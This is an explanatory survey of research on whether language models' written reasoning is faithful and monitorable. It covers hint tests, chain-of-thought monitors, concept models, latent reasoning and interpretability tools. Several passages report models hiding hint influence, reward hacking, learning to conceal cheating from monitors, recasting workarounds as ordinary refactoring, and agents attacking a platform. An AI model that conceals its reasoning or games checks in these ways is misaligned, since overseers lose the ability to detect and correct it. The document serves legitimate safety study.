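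Reliance on written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, and all the models relied on it less when the sums were easier. A model that can do a task without written reasoning has less need to use it.

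Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to compare with its written reasoning. Their tests can show that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that it describes the whole process. The models they tested are also old and, unlike current ones, were not trained to reason at length.

### Planting a hint in the question

Another test changes the question instead of the written reasoning. A researcher records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced its answer. If the reasoning also doesn't mention the hint, that influence did not pass through the written reasoning.

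Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models had been trained to reason at length, but their written reasoning was still incomplete.

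*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to more models and compares the reasoning with the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged it in 97.8% of its reasoning texts and 5.3% of its answers. An auditor who reads these models' reasoning would therefore learn of many influences that a user who sees only the answer would miss.

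The same paper reports a rate of 95.5% for R1's reasoning, far above Anthropic's figure of 39%. The two tests use different hints and count acknowledgements differently, and a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for its answer. *Lie to Me* warns that absolute rates depend on the classifier used to judge the texts, although the ranking of the models was stable. It also found that models were less likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. A single percentage for "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

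A model's explanation of its answer can also omit an influence that came from its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts a sentence into a model's reasoning, telling the model to omit something expected, such as Einstein, and giving a reason that is either mild or deliberately outrageous. The researchers then check whether the model discloses the reason. As the title indicates, the inserted text changed what the models wrote, but the models did not acknowledge it. An auditor should therefore not accept a model's later explanation in place of the original reasoning text.

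### Asking for a label before a decision

Developers sometimes ask for something easier to check than free text, such as a label that the model must write before it decides. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing a label first improves the decisions of an assistant that stores facts about its user. The assistant must choose whether to use a stored fact, ignore it, update it or ask the user about it. If an old record lists the user as vegetarian and a newer one shows that she eats meat again, the label would be "conflicting or superseded" and the right decision would be to update the stored fact.

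An early trial with 480 examples suggested that prompts asking for a label produced large gains. But those prompts also differed from the others in length and instructions, and the examples' wording made the right decision easy to predict. A simple program that used only word frequencies chose it 89.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 160 new examples, with four versions of each of 40 scenarios. Only the stored history differed between versions, so that each of the four decisions was correct in one of them.

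The table gives the share of correct decisions. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparisons that matter are within each one.

| Experiment | Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a label | Decision only | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| | Label and decision | 44.6% | 58.1% |
| Supplying a label | Decision only | 45.4% | 53.1% |
| | Researchers supply the correct label | 52.7% | 65.0% |
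| | Researchers supply a wrong label | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| | Code turns the model's label into a decision | 46.9% | 52.5% |

Asking for a label made no statistically significant difference to either model. Average accuracy overstated both models' competence. Llama never got all four versions of a scenario right, and GPT-OSS got all four right in only 1.7% of cases without the label and 5.0% with it.

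Supplying a label did change the decisions, with a difference of about 15 points between a correct label and a wrong one. This is much weaker evidence than the shop's intervention test on its record, because each of the four labels goes with exactly one of the four decisions, so supplying the label amounts to supplying the answer. Similarly, if the kettle record had a field reading "outcome: accept", changing it to "refuse" would change the reply but wouldn't show whether the assistant had counted the days or applied the returns rule. "Days since purchase: 12" is a better field to test because it determines the outcome only in combination with a rule.

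The experiment also leaves a bypass open, because the model can still read the history and the request when it decides.

The setup in the last row of the table removes this bypass, because the code receives only the label. This makes errors easy to locate, since any wrong decision must come from a wrong label. However, accuracy was about the same as with no label at all, because the models were bad at choosing the label.

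### Why long tasks force reasoning into the text

A model's written reasoning can help reveal misbehaviour even when it is unreliable. A developer can have a second model, called a monitor, read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call the readable reasoning of current models a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They recommend using such monitors alongside other safety methods.

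Their main argument is that a Transformer cannot do all the work of a sufficiently long task in its activations. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To get a result from a high layer back to a low one, the model has to write a token, which it then reads in at the bottom. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer performs one step. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, needs ten passes through the network, so the model has to pass intermediate results through the text at least nine times.

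This guarantees less than a sole channel does, because nine tokens are not many and the model can still read the question at every point. The argument also doesn't prove that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues base that claim on the observation that models learn from human writing and by default use words in their ordinary way. They accept that the text for a hard task might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

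Some tasks are hard enough that a model must reason in writing to complete them. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they do not need to, and this has helped researchers catch misbehaviour. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack". But this tendency can disappear, so the absence of suspicious text on an easy task is poor evidence that a model is safe. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more in their activations.

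*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's own assessment afterwards was that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

### How training can spoil the evidence

A model that is penalised during training when a monitor catches it planning to cheat can avoid the penalty and still cheat. In an invented example, a model earns 1 point for passing a test by cheating and an average of 0.4 for honest attempts, but loses 0.5 if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning.

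| Behaviour | Points for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If a model is penalised when its written reasoning reveals cheating, it earns the most reward by cheating without writing about it, and a larger penalty would not change that. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that, with enough training against a monitor, a model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. The monitor then flagged fewer problems, although the behaviour had not improved.

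In concept bottleneck models, by contrast, training on the intermediate representation made the concepts more accurate. This worked because a person can look at a photograph and decide whether the bird has a black wing. Nobody has a record of a language model's true reasoning to use as the right answer, so a trainer can reward only text that looks right. That reward favors such text whatever the model does internally.

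Developers can influence the written reasoning even if they don't directly reward or penalise it. Korbak and colleagues explain that the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also make the reasoning look good. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other causes, such as accidentally showing the grader the reasoning, and adds a further cause of its own, a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted.

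*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate written reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it includes everything a reader would need to reach the answer. The paper advises against training on these ratings, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that supervising the written reasoning could make models behave better, in which case a large gain in safety might justify a small loss of monitorability. A developer making that trade would need evidence from outside the reasoning text that the training had worked, because the training would have made the text less reliable.

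### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that, when made to reason in ways that monitors miss, Astra did so better than Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Astra performed a task, and a monitor answered a question about what it had done. Some questions asked whether a planted change, such as a hint, had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheated. The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

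g-mean² = (share of real cases detected) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it leaves none of the others unflagged.

Given only the reasoning, the monitor scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra's reasoning was often short and sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction, and OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

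The length of the written reasoning does not fully explain how much it reveals. In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even long reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The opinion bypassed the reasoning, as the hints did in Anthropic's test. In another test, on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more often described it as getting round the rules. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

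Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. Part of this is real progress, since Astra's answers in the health test mentioned the patient's opinion more often, the opposite of the pattern in *Lie to Me*. But the score in one sabotage test rose because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done, which is not progress. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions, so the reasoning is still worth reading.

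OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI argues that Astra respects safety and security limits more reliably than Sol. It also says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations.

The design of future models may matter more than Astra's scores. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped Transformer, which can send a token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, although Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A 100-layer network could do the 1,000-step calculation described above in ten loops, without writing anything down. Models that reasoned entirely in vectors would leave no text to monitor. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending looping.

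Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and found that each measures faithfulness and legibility in its own way, so outsiders can't rank the models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests covering hints, altered text and paraphrases. Most of the results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified evaluators the raw reasoning and enough detail about a model's architecture to check whether it still needs to write its reasoning down.

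## The Large Concept Model and Drexler's proposal for a language of vectors

A model that works in vectors can still produce readable text. Meta's Large Concept Model, presented in December 2024, represents each sentence as one vector, and a decoder can turn any of these vectors back into a sentence. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) calls the vectors "concepts". Unlike the named concepts in a concept bottleneck model, these vectors are made up of numbers that have no individually assigned meanings.

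The system has three parts. An encoder turns each sentence of the input into a vector, the concept model predicts the vectors of the next sentences, and a decoder turns those vectors into text. The researchers took the encoder and decoder from SONAR, an earlier Meta system, and trained only the concept model.

### One vector for a sentence in any of 200 languages

*SONAR* (2023) introduced encoders and decoders that share one set of vectors across languages. The text encoder averages a Transformer's outputs over a sentence to get 1,024 numbers, however long the sentence is. During training, the decoder received only these numbers and had to translate the sentence or, if the encoder had read a damaged copy, restore the original. Training also penalised differences between the vectors of sentences with the same meaning, as *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024)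 explains. "I want my money back" and its French translation should therefore have similar vectors. The developers then trained speech encoders to produce the same vectors from recordings.

SONAR's vectors are in effect an interlingua that a network learned from translated sentences. As in interlingual translation, adding a language requires a new encoder and decoder but no change to the model between them. Unlike KANT's frames, which had labelled slots that a person could read, a SONAR vector is a list of numbers that must be decoded into text before a person can read it.

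### Predicting the next sentence

The simplest version, Base-LCM, learns to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the vector of the sentence that really came next:

loss = Σₙ ‖ *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) − *x*ₙ ‖²

Here *x*ₙ is the vector of the *n*th sentence and *f* is the concept model. This works badly because most texts can continue in several ways. "The kettle arrived on Monday" might be followed by "It works well" or "It leaks". If the two are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of their vectors, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

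Barrault and colleagues got better results with diffusion, a method common in image generators. During training, they mix a sentence's vector with random noise, and the model learns to recover the original vector from the noisy one and the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 40 steps. Different starting noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can produce one continuation instead of averaging them all. The One-Tower version uses a single network, while the Two-Tower version uses one network to process the preceding sentences and another to remove the noise.

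A third approach, Quant-LCM, approximates each vector as a sum of entries from 64 fixed lists. The model builds the sum one list at a time, from coarse to fine, by predicting either the entry or the vector it should approximate.

The researchers compared versions of the Large Concept Model with about 1.6 billion parameters on story writing, along with an ordinary language model of similar size trained on the same data. They scored the stories with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100, and with another network that rated coherence from 0 to 1.

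| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting entries | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Quant-LCM, predicting vectors | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary language model | 34.9 | 0.98 |

The best concept models came close to the ordinary one but did not beat it.

### Summaries and unfamiliar languages

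Barrault and colleagues then built a Two-Tower model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on summarising news. The table compares it with two ordinary language models of about the same size. Other networks rated the summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for coverage of the main ideas.

| Measure and news collection | Large Concept Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
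| ROUGE-L, CNN/Daily Mail | 36.5 | 35.0 | 36.1 | reference |
| ROUGE-L, XSum | 23.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 | reference |
| Fluency, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Fluency, XSum | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Main ideas, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Main ideas, XSum | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The concept model has the most overlap with the human summaries but the lowest scores for fluency and coverage. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the scoring networks give higher scores to text written by language models, since human summaries often score lower too. That bias can't explain the fluency result on XSum, where the human summaries scored highest.

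On documents of about 5,000 words, Llama did much better than the concept model. For summaries a twentieth as long as the original, Llama's ROUGE-L score was 37.7 and the concept model's was 26.9. The concept model was trained on few long documents, and the researchers say Llama's training data may have included the test material.

The concept model had learned only from English text, but it could summarise news in 42 languages because SONAR could already encode and decode them. It scored 30.4 in Vietnamese and more than 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. Scores in different languages are hard to compare because they depend on how the scoring program divides text into words.

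Across the six test languages that both systems officially support, the concept model averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. Nearly all of this lead comes from English, where they scored 23.5 and 20.7; without it, both average about 19.5. Matching Llama in languages absent from the concept model's own training is still impressive and supports the idea that the model can learn a task once and apply it across languages.

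### Later concept models

The shared vectors also allow new kinds of input. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* converts images and video into SONAR vectors, which the original concept model can process even though it was trained only on English text. The paper uses a newer version of SONAR that supports 1,500 written languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes this version, which was initially trained on 202 languages.

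*SONAR-LLM* (2025) still predicts a vector for the next sentence, but during training the unchanged SONAR decoder turns this vector into words, and the model learns from errors in the words. This directly penalises a vector that is close to the right one but decodes into the wrong sentence. According to the paper's abstract, *SONAR-LLM* generates text of competitive quality without the slow diffusion steps.

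Two designs from 2026 don't use the sentence as their unit. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts concepts, each covering a fixed number of tokens. In one comparison, adding layers for this raised the average of nine test scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that builds each predicted concept from entries in learned lists, so it can't produce arbitrary vectors. These concepts are less useful to an auditor than SONAR's, because a group of tokens may start or end in the middle of a sentence, and training rewards a concept for helping to predict what follows, whether or not a person could state what it means.

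### Reading the vectors back

In the Large Concept Model, the concept model receives only sentence vectors, so all information from the input reaches the output through them. An auditor can decode each vector and compare the result with the original sentence.

The comparison tests the encoder and the decoder together. SONAR's original decoder restored sentences from web pages with a BLEU score of 75.7. Barrault and colleagues retrained only the decoder, and the score rose to 87.5, so the original decoder must have caused many of the errors. If the shop used such a system and "2 March" came back as "3 March", the concept model might still have received the right date.

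A small change to a vector can also change the sentence abruptly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) moves in steps from the vector for a bad restaurant review to that for a good one. A quarter of the way along, the decoded sentence is unchanged. Halfway along, "terrible" food has become "excellent", but the service is still slow. The paper takes the sensible intermediate sentences as a sign that SONAR represents meaning well. The example also shows that many different vectors decode into the same sentence, so an auditor cannot tell from the sentence alone whether a small change to its vector would change the meaning.

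Barrault and colleagues measured this sensitivity by adding different amounts of noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and decoding the results. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones. The most fragile 5% were typically web links, references, identification codes and numbers. These are often the details that matter most in a record, such as the order number in the customer's message about the kettle.

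Another problem is that the vectors the model predicts may not match any real sentence. On web text, Base-LCM's predictions were closer to the correct vectors (a squared distance of 0.204) than the Two-Tower model's (0.265). After the researchers decoded the predictions into sentences and encoded those sentences again, both distances were 0.261. The decoder had turned Base-LCM's predictions into sentences whose vectors differed noticeably from the predictions.

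The model uses its own predicted vectors, rather than the decoded sentences, to predict what comes next, so information missing from the decoded text could influence later sentences. To test for this, an auditor could decode each predicted vector, encode the resulting sentence and give the model this new vector instead. If the rest of the text changed substantially, the model had probably been using information that the sentence did not express. Always running the system this way would make later sentences depend only on readable text, but it would require more computation and might reduce quality.

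Barrault and colleagues trained a version of the Large Concept Model that predicts a vector for the topic of the next paragraph before writing it. An auditor could decode this plan and check whether the paragraph follows it. The plan improved coherence slightly, from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5.

### How much a sentence vector could hold

A rough calculation shows how much room there is for leakage. If a computer stores each of the 1,024 numbers in 32 bits, the vector can hold at most

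1,024 × 32 = 32,768 bits

A sentence of 20 words, at 10 bits a word, contains

20 × 10 = 200 bits

The vector could therefore hold about 160 times as much information as the sentence. The figure for the vector is an upper bound, and SONAR surely uses far less. The figure for the sentence assumes ten bits per word, which is enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely words, but many words in a real sentence are easier to predict than that.

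Quant-LCM gives a more realistic sense of scale. Each of its 64 lists has 8,192 entries, so choosing one from every list takes 64 × log₂ 8,192 = 832 bits. That is about four times the assumed 200 bits, yet vectors rebuilt from these choices kept only about 70% of the original BLEU score. However, SONAR's developers did not design its vectors for such compression, so the 832 bits do not measure their content either.

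A model doesn't necessarily use the spare room in its vectors. The encoder stayed fixed while the concept model was trained, so the encoder could not learn to add hidden information to its vectors to help the concept model, as the first stage of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model can. But the encoder may still capture details that the decoder leaves out, such as the customer's tone, and the concept model can learn to use them.

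### Drexler's graphs of vectors

A single vector for a whole sentence has no separate parts for an auditor to check. Three years earlier, K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a medium that would keep the parts separate. His *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) calls it quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). QNRs are graphs with vectors at their nodes and links that relate the vectors much as grammar relates words. AI systems would use them to build a shared store of knowledge that they could all read, correct and extend.

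For "The boy wants to go", an AMR graph has the labels `boy`, `want-01` and `go-01`. A QNR could have the same shape with a vector in place of each label. The boy's vector might also represent his age and appearance, and the links would still show that he is the one who would go.

Drexler argues that such graphs can express more than any human language. A vector can represent any word, as well as things that words describe poorly, such as a particular face. A graph can represent any grammatical structure, as well as other kinds of structure. He acknowledges that this argument is not enough to support the stronger claim that QNRs would greatly outperform human language in practice.

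He also expects a shared store to be more efficient than a single huge network. Large language models had memorised details as obscure as the first 824 digits of pi, and he finds it implausible that training a trillion-parameter network is the best way to store such facts. A system could instead look them up by searching for similar vectors. Networks could learn to use QNRs by translating sentences into them and back, or by filling in missing parts of a graph.

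Drexler expects QNRs to be easier to interpret than the inside of an ordinary network, because they would tend to have distinct parts with distinct meanings. Some would translate fairly well into ordinary language. In what he considers the worst plausible case, people could recognize a graph's general subject, such as stars rather than molecules, but could not understand most of its content.

These two arguments are in tension because the more a QNR expresses that words cannot, the less of it a person can check in words. For example, an auditor might confirm from the links that the boy is the one who wants to go, but miss a false detail in the vector that represents him.

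Drexler sees three uses in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Systems could combine laws, court records, history and fiction into a detailed model of what people value, including where they disagree. People could correct a false or harmful entry in the store, and every system that relied on it would receive the correction without retraining. A system choosing between actions could consult the store to judge how people would regard the results.

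### Objections to the proposal

One critic objected that a readable store would not make the system readable. If a network performs well because it has a complicated model of the world that people can't understand, forcing it to write simple graphs will only move the complexity into the networks that read and write the store. A more powerful learning process would also make the restriction easier to bypass.

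Drexler replied that this treats AI as a single agent with one learning process. He expects many separate services, each with little more than the resources its task requires. Skills such as driving or conversation might remain in opaque networks, but general knowledge would be in the store, and designers could influence what went into each.

Drexler's answer is strongest where separately trained systems have to read one another's entries, because a private code would be useless to the others. It is weaker for systems trained together, because leakage in concept layers shows that two networks can come to share information outside the stated meanings even when nobody intends it.

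Others asked for an exact definition of a QNR. One reader could not see how the proposal defined a grammar for vectors that covered both logic and ordinary language. Drexler writes that there is no sharp line between QNRs and existing combinations of graphs and vectors. That breadth is reasonable in a research programme, but auditing a stage requires a standard for deciding which graph correctly represents a given sentence, and the proposal doesn't include one.

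Another objection is that meanings can drift, since words change their meanings as knowledge grows and a neural network's vectors change when it learns. An entry stored one year might therefore have a different meaning in a network trained the next. Drexler does not appear to have answered this objection. The Large Concept Model avoids drift by keeping its encoder fixed, but Barrault and colleagues accept that a fixed encoder may be less suitable than one trained with the rest of the system. A shared store would need either a fixed encoder or a way to translate old entries whenever the vectors changed.

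Drexler thought that QNRs were arguably already in use in 2021. Their ingredients were, but a large, shared body of knowledge written as graphs of vectors does not appear to exist yet. Many systems search documents by comparing vectors, but they retrieve ordinary text. The Large Concept Model predicts vectors, but it arranges them in a simple sequence and keeps no store that people or other systems can edit.

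### Reasoning without text

Other researchers have dropped the requirement that a vector decode into anything. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A model using Coconut feeds its activations straight back in as the next input, instead of writing a token and reading it back. It can switch to ordinary text to answer.

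Coconut learns from written solutions, which training gradually removes. Suppose a solution has the steps "2/3 means 2 March", "that was 12 days ago" and "12 is less than 30". The model first learns to write all three. A vector then replaces the first step, and the model learns to write the other two. In the end, vectors replace all the steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss after *k* of the *M* steps have gone:

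loss = −log *P*(steps *k* + 1 to *M* | *h*ₖ, *x*), averaged over the training examples

Here *x* is the question and *h*ₖ is the latest vector. The formula rewards a vector for helping to predict the remaining steps, not for preserving the step it replaced. The first vector could represent 2 March, the 12 days or only a decision to accept the return, so an auditor has no standard for what it should contain.

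Reasoning in vectors may be faster than reasoning in tokens, since many leading models write thousands of tokens to answer a question. It may also be more flexible, because a vector can keep several possibilities open. Writing a token commits the model to one line of reasoning, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* points out that this commitment also has the benefit of making exact calculation possible.

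Attempts to decode these vectors have had mixed results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut's vectors were far from those of ordinary words and seemed to act mainly as placeholders. They tended to reflect superficial patterns in the training data rather than steps of reasoning.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that the words closest to each vector often match the steps of the expected solution, and that the match helps predict whether the answer is right. But the paper first checks whether a model needs its vectors at all, and looks for the expected steps in models that do. If a model can answer without its vectors, even a perfect decoding of them wouldn't explain the answer.

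An expected solution is also easier to find than an unexpected one. An auditor who knows to look for "12" might decode it from a vector but miss that the model was responding to the customer's politeness.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies sums with one-digit answers, which are easy to check. It decodes each step into the five most likely tokens. When the model gets the sum right, the correct digit tends to rise in the ranking, and when it gets the sum wrong, the ranking fluctuates or drifts. This could help flag unreliable answers, but it shows only which answer the model is approaching, not why.

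Interventions can provide stronger evidence. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) identifies directions in the vectors that seem to correspond to steps of reasoning, then adjusts the vectors along them while the model runs. This improved reasoning without retraining in models with up to 8 billion parameters, so in these models, at least, the vectors affect the answer. Better scores alone don't show that a direction has the meaning the researchers give it. Showing that would take a test like the one on the shop's record.

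## Looking for an intermediate representation inside a trained model

The developers of a concept bottleneck model or of the Large Concept Model decide where the intermediate representation will be. An ordinary language model has no layer designated for this purpose. It is trained to predict the next token, and the activations that pass between its layers are a by-product of that training. Some of those activations might still represent what the input means. If researchers could find and read them, auditors could divide existing models into stages without rebuilding them around a concept layer.

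### Meaning shared between languages

A representation of meaning should be much the same for a sentence and its translation, so multilingual models are a natural place to look for one. In 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained single networks to translate between several languages, using a marker at the start of the input to specify the target language. A network that had learned Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could also translate Portuguese to Spanish, though less accurately than a system that translated through English. When the researchers plotted vectors from a network trained on English, Japanese and Korean, sentences with the same meaning tended to cluster together, which they took as a sign of an interlingua. The clustering shows that the vectors were similar, but doesn't establish what information they encoded.

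In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and colleagues tracked how a model's activations change from layer to layer using the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into next-word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. When Llama 2 translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the English word "flower" had a higher probability than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the last layer. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages, not that they literally work in English.

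Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern later that year for computer code, arithmetic, images and sound. They also changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text by adding vectors made from English words. This is better evidence than a cluster because it shows that the shared part of the activations affects the output.

The most detailed test came from Anthropic in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are recurring patterns in the activations that seem to have a meaning. Some features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others tracked the language of the answer. The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time:

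| Features replaced | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" with "synonym" | A word for "small" in the language of the question |
| "Small" with "hot" | A word for "cold" in the language of the question |
| One language with another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The operation, the concept and the language could therefore vary separately, rather like slots in a KANT frame. But the languages shared only part of the computation. Features near the beginning and end of the network were more specific to each language, and the shared features had stronger connections to English words. The model also answered with a single word, so the experiment doesn't show that it represents the meaning of a whole sentence in this form.

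### From activations to a list of features

Researchers can't find features by looking at the numbers in an activation one at a time, because each number usually contributes to several unrelated ideas. A sparse dictionary separates them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation *h* as a much longer list of numbers *a*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

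*a* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Da* + *c*

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c*. Each entry in *a* is a feature, with its own fixed vector in *D*. To rebuild the activation, the dictionary multiplies each active feature's vector by its value in *a* and adds up the results. Training runs over activations from a large amount of text and minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ

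The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second favours lists with few active features. A person or a language model then reads the passages in which a feature was most active and names the feature, for example "smallness". In a concept bottleneck model, the name is chosen before training, which then fits the numbers to it.

Lindsey and colleagues used a variant that imitates part of the model's computation. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Their dictionary takes the feedforward blocks' inputs as its own input and predicts the blocks' outputs. Replacing all the blocks with this dictionary gives a replacement model, whose feedforward steps consist entirely of features.

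The obvious test is to run both models on the same text and compare their next tokens. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. With their largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the two models chose the same token about half the time. That dictionary left about 12% of the variation in the blocks' outputs unexplained. These errors can build up, because an error at one layer changes what the next layer receives.

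To explain a particular answer, the researchers add the unexplained remainder back in and copy the original model's attention patterns. These additions make the replacement model give exactly the same answer as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features alone are enough to produce it. The remainder is an unlabeled bypass, much like the residual in Steerling. Lindsey and colleagues report that the resulting diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment with "small" is more reliable than that figure suggests, because they tested those features by intervening on the original model.

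### Forcing activations into codes

Another way to deal with the remainder is to stop the model from using it. Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman did this in *Codebook Features* (2023). At each layer, they replaced the activation with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed list, and discarded whatever the codes didn't capture. They then trained the model further to work within this limit.

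This leaves much less room for leakage. Choosing 8 codes from a list of 10,000, for example, can convey at most

log₂ [10,000! / (8! × 9,992!)] ≈ 91 bits

A SONAR sentence vector can hold up to 32,768 bits. Switching on a code also had roughly the effect its apparent meaning suggested, such as changing the topic of the generated text.

Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest, but their largest language model had only 410 million parameters. Developers would also have to retrain any model they wanted to audit this way. After training, people still have to work out what each code means, and the codes appear at every layer instead of at a single hand-over between stages.

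### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that doesn't need a trained dictionary or names chosen afterwards. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a slight change to an activation at one layer would change the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer, which converts any activation *h* into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

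scores = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

*U* is the model's own matrix for turning its last layer into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce eventually, though not necessarily next. Each word also has its own vector, which researchers can add to an activation or remove from it.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced one word's vector with another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

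| Task | Vector swapped | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big → long, both in English | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| End of a rhyming couplet | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
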